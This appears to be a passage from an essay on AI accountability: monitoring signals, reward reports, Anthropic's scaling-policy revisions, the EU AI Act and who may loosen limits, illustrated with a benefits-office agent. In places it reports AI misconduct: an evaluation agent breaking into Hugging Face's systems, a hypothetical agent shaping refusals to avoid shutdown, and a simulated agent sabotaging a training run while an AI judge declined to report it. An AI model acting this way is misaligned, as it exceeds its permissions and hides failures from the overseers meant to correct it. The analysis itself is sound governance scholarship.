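The autonomy signal depends heavily on how automation-only decisions are defined. Basir describes them as decisions made without meaningful human review, a chance to override or a way to contest them. Suppose caseworkers review 30% of claims and every claimant can appeal. If only review counts, the signal is 0.30, far below the threshold. If a right of appeal is enough, the signal is 1, even if no one ever appeals.

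When a signal crosses its threshold, the system can return to an earlier version of the model, restrict what it does, send more cases to people, change the interface or start retraining. Basir suggests choosing the smallest intervention that brings every signal back within its limits, where "smallest" takes account of lost throughput, extra work for staff and delays. In a hospital example, the system detects that performance has worsened for some patients and that staff are relying on it more. The board then approves a partial return to the earlier model, stricter limits on automatic recommendations and retraining with more data on the affected patients.

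Such an intervention may not exist. If the office sends caseworkers more claims to restore the autonomy signal, the caseworkers' cognitive burden may exceed its baseline. Somebody then has to hire more caseworkers or decide which limit to break.

Basir describes the design-time safeguards as binding, but the main training step only adds a fixed penalty. With θ for the model's parameters, L for its loss on the task, cᵢ for the social costs and η for the step size, the update is

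θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ × the sum over i of ∇cᵢ(θ)).

The training step doesn't include the limits on the costs, so the weight λ penalizes a cost well within its limit as strongly as one that exceeds it. Basir also offers two stricter options, projection and a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person.

Basir explicitly claims no formal guarantee that the system will stay within its limits. The case studies of the hospital, a network of self-driving cars and a public benefits system are illustrations without data, and Basir leaves implementation and evaluation to future work. The stack is therefore best read as a list of things to monitor and people to appoint, including a redress officer who handles appeals and corrects contested decisions. Basir warns that without trained auditors and clear procedures for appeals, even a well-monitored system may comply only symbolically.

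### Recording what a system optimises

Monitoring can detect a rise in refusals without showing that someone had changed the reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a document, to be written before deployment, that sets out what a reinforcement learning system optimises and the risks of that choice. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) developed this into a report that designers keep updating while the system is in use.

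The report's six sections cover the system's basic details, its goals, its effects on institutions and people, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Designers have to list the measures in the reward and explain how they chose the weights. They also list "oversight metrics", which matter but aren't in the reward, and explain why they left them out. For the benefits office, these might include the gap between groups A and B. Another entry describes how people can contest a decision.

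The most useful part for accountability is the changelog, which records each update and the reason for it. If someone lowered the penalty that makes the agent refer claims, the changelog would at least show who was running the system at the time and their stated goal. Designers also name events that require a new review, such as a metric leaving its safe range or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit.

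Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. Their report raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. The example shows that the format leads to good questions, but it doesn't show that the answers change what a company does. Because the designers write the report themselves, a forum would also need a way to check it.

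### Whether adjusting a model is a sanction

If the benefits agent wrongly refuses hundreds of claims, the office can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that none of this holds the agent accountable. A scientist tempted to hide a failed check knows that doing so may damage her career, which can deter her. An AI system has no career or professional standing to lose. Adjusting it is engineering feedback, while the real consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch the accountability asymmetry.

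The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or less reliable than humans. DeBardeleben applies it to the intrusion of July 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and no person had individually directed any of them. But OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed, so saying that the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place.

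Reinforcement learning arguably does make future consequences matter to an agent, as when the benefits agent made its refusals look more reasonable to avoid a shutdown. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might respond to penalties, but warns that they might also resist shutdown or conceal defects. Giving an agent something to lose could therefore make it harder to hold anyone to account.

A stronger reply is that nobody needs to sanction the agent. We hold the people and organisations that make and use autopilots or medical devices accountable, rather than the devices. Bovens's definition fits this view because the actor can be an organisation. DeBardeleben considers the reply partly right, and says that the argument depends on it. The remaining objection is that liability determines who pays after a failure, but something also has to stop the harmful action beforehand.

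This disagreement is smaller than it first appears. DeBardeleben acknowledges that liability can also work in advance, because an organisation that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The practical question is whether the organisation then puts controls in place. DeBardeleben recommends narrow permissions, logs that nobody can alter, independent approval for sensitive actions and a way to undo them.

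A second AI model's approval may not be independent. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which one agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A reviewer with different information and a different task is more likely to notice a problem, though DeBardeleben presents this as a way to reduce risk, not as proof of safety.

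It also matters who in the organisation bears the consequences. If the manager gets credit for reducing referrals while the caseworker's name goes on every refusal, a sanction for a wrong refusal will probably fall on the caseworker. The manager would then have little reason to stop the agent from repeating the mistake.

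## Who can set, change or waive a limit

Suppose a shield stops the benefits office's agent from deciding a claim alone whenever that would leave caseworkers with fewer than 30% of claims. The agent can't get around the shield, but the manager who gets credit for reducing referrals may also control the file that contains the rule. If that manager can change 30% to 20% without anyone's approval, the rule is only advisory for the office.

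She could also weaken the rule without changing the number. She could count a claim as referred if a caseworker merely gets a copy of it, check compliance only in quiet months, or exempt any week she considers an emergency. If the same number of claims arrives every week, and the agent refers 30% of them in 42 weeks and none in the ten exempt weeks, caseworkers decide about 24% of the year's claims, but the office can still report 30%.

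Whether a limit restrains the office therefore depends on who can set its value, measure compliance, stop the system, grant exceptions and decide which limit takes priority when two conflict. People are most tempted to use these powers when the limit is active, because relaxing it can increase the reward only then. In the earlier example, cutting the minimum from 30% to 29% would add 600 to the office's reward over 100,000 claims. A limit that nobody has changed for years may never have been active.

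### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

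Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies if a competitor that can't make such an argument is close behind.

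Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good evidence that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted slowly. One company alone might be unable to implement some of the safeguards that later thresholds would have required. The policy itself adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

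According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. However, they note that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They conclude that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow.

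That seems right about honesty. But Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it withdrew the pledge before the pledge could stop anything. Nobody outside the company had the power to refuse the change.

### Changing the test

Anthropic also keeps a public record of smaller changes. In 2024, it reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but it made the change after missing the deadline.

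Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. That month, it also amended the level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Its reason was that the threats in question didn't depend on an employee stealing a model.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed several times. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to fully replace an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly accelerate research but other factors slow it down by as much.

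A company still learning how to test its models will have to revise its tests. Some of Anthropic's policy changes also strengthened oversight. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. But the reviewers' only power is to publish criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and the board approves changes to the policy. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether the company changed a threshold because it had learned more or because it wanted to continue developing its models.

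Anthropic also grades its own progress towards safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the result is a real achievement if that comparison was fair.

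### Stopping by choice

A company can still pause without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, eleven days after its stock market debut. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

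This is good evidence that a flexible policy can lead to expensive precautions, but weaker evidence that they will last. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. He could also decide that he is satisfied and let the delay end.

OpenAI made a similar choice in September. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. One could write this limit as a cost of 1 for every unauthorised action. The limit had a practical effect, since failing the test stopped the release. But OpenAI ran the test and decided what to do about the result, so it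 could have released the model anyway.

A day after that report, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An external auditor could take over some of the measuring, but the companies keep the power to stop a model or make an exception, and any of them could legally ignore the auditor.

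### The burden of proof before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI also proposed that a frontier training run should continue only after a safety case has been made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well, including training. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

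Requiring a safety case, meaning a convincing argument for safety, changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's biological tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. Even with the same tests and threshold, the company would have to stop training if it needed a safety case to proceed, but would continue if the rule stopped training only when tests demonstrated danger.

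Someone still has to decide whether a safety case is convincing. If the developer decides, the safety case may improve the developer's thinking without restricting what it does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would go further. As Mathur explains, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release or even internal training and deployment.

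Illinois SB 315 deals with independent audits, and therefore with the power to measure. How much an audit can reveal depends on what the auditor may examine. Anthropic's policy already provides for a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company followed its own procedures. If Anthropic raised a threshold with the board's approval, the reviewer would find nothing wrong. The auditor must also be financially independent enough to give a bad report. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its risk reports exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company. Under these rules, reviewers also should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

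### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives some of these powers to public authorities. It classes systems used in certain areas as high-risk, including those used in public authorities' decisions on benefits. The provider, who develops the high-risk system, and the deployer, who uses it, have separate duties.

Record-keeping is the easiest duty to turn into a constraint, such as the earlier ban on decisions without a full log entry. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the provider has to work out which events are relevant, and if a claimant appeals after eight months, the office may have lawfully deleted the log.

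The transparency duty in Article 13 mainly protects the deployer. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 86 gives claimants a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. A computer can check whether the instructions include an error rate for group B and whether the office sent an explanation, but a person has to judge whether the explanation was clear.

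Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The office could test the stop button every week and require it to work every time. However, the Act doesn't generally set the share of decisions a person must review. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A shield could enforce the two confirmations, but it couldn't ensure that either person checked the match carefully.

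Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort future inputs, a duty especially relevant to reinforcement learning. Such distortion could happen at the benefits office if people in group B who were wrongly refused stopped applying and the agent learned from the remaining claims. A limit on the group gap could express part of this duty, but the Act neither defines the gap nor sets the limit ε. Until standards or regulators do so, a provider can choose the definition under which its system looks best.

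The following table compares Anthropic's policy with the Act.

| Power | Anthropic's policy | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | The European Parliament and the Council |
| Choose the number | Anthropic | Often the provider |
| Measure | Anthropic, with some outside review | The provider, subject to checks by national authorities |
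| Stop the system | Anthropic | The provider or a national authority |
| Interpret or grant exceptions | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | National authorities can allow temporary exceptions in urgent cases |

A provider can also avoid most of the duties for high-risk systems if its system falls outside that category. The Act lets providers assess this themselves in some cases, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that they still have to register the system in an EU database. Having a human formally make the final decision may not be enough to take a system outside the category, because the European Commission's draft guidance on employment decisions is based on the system's actual influence, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

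### Penalties and postponed dates

Breaching the high-risk duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

Whether a fine deters a company also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion saves €2 million a year by neglecting human oversight and faces a maximum fine of €30 million. If it has a 5% chance each year of receiving that fine, the expected penalty is €1.5 million a year, which is less than it saves. Public bodies may face even less pressure, because each member state decides to what extent they can be fined. For a benefits office, an order to stop using the system could matter more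 than a fine.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

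The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have applied. Legislators, like companies, sometimes relax a limit just before it takes effect. Here they used a public procedure, and the companies subject to the duties couldn't have made this change alone. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states were behind in setting up their authorities. But the new dates are fixed. If they had depended on the standards, anyone who could delay the standards could also have delayed the law.

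A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid significant changes. The original Act set a separate compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a benefits office couldn't rely on this exemption indefinitely.

Some critics of the postponement want stricter rules, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU only delayed them instead of fixing them.

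### When two limits conflict

Someone also has to decide which limit to relax when the office can't meet them all. In the earlier example, the office has to reserve contested claims for caseworkers, keep their queue to at most 200 and meet a legal deadline. It can't do all three if the queue is full and another 40 contested claims are about to reach their deadline.

| Rule that yields | What happens to the 40 claims | Who is worse off |
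|---|---|---|
| Queue limit | They join the queue, which grows to 240 | Caseworkers and others in the queue |
| Deadline | They wait | The 40 claimants |
| Reserved decisions | The agent decides them | Claimants whom the agent wrongly refuses |

If the manager chooses on the day, she may well let the agent decide. Doing so spares the office a total penalty of 24, at the earlier rate of 0.6 for each contested claim that the agent refers. A ranking set in advance would remove that temptation. Software could apply the ranking, as Nayebi's weights put deference above the task, but people would still have to choose the order.

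The source of each rule can help decide which one should yield. If a statute sets the deadline and the right to a human decision, but the manager set the queue limit, then the queue limit should yield. If caseworkers still can't reach all 40 claims in time, the two statutory rules conflict, and the manager shouldn't choose between them. The legislature could provide a fallback, such as paying the claimants provisionally until a caseworker decides.

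Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead also settles a conflict in advance. The need for a strong safety argument takes priority over progress, but only until the company believes it is losing its lead. Critics may dislike that order, but they can read it before the conflict arises. They could not do so if the company made the same kind of choice by giving each goal a weight and keeping the weights private.

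### Making a limit harder to loosen

Flexible limits make sense when nobody knows the right number. A permanent three-month interval would have prolonged the rushed testing that Anthropic described. If a 30% referral rule leaves caseworkers too tired to read the files, keeping the rule on principle would help nobody. But pressure to relax a limit is strongest when the limit is restricting decisions, and the people who would gain from relaxing it often know the most about why it should change.

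One compromise is to make loosening a limit harder than tightening it. The office could let the manager raise the referral minimum immediately, but require an outside body's approval and 90 days' notice before she lowers it. Claimants would then have time to object. Anthropic's policy applies the same rules to loosening and tightening, and a new version only has to be public by the day it takes effect.

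A notice period also keeps a bad limit in force for longer. The office might therefore need emergency exceptions that expire automatically and are granted by someone other than the manager. It should also include the exempt weeks in its yearly referral rate, so that a year with ten weeks of no referrals is reported as 24% rather than 30%.
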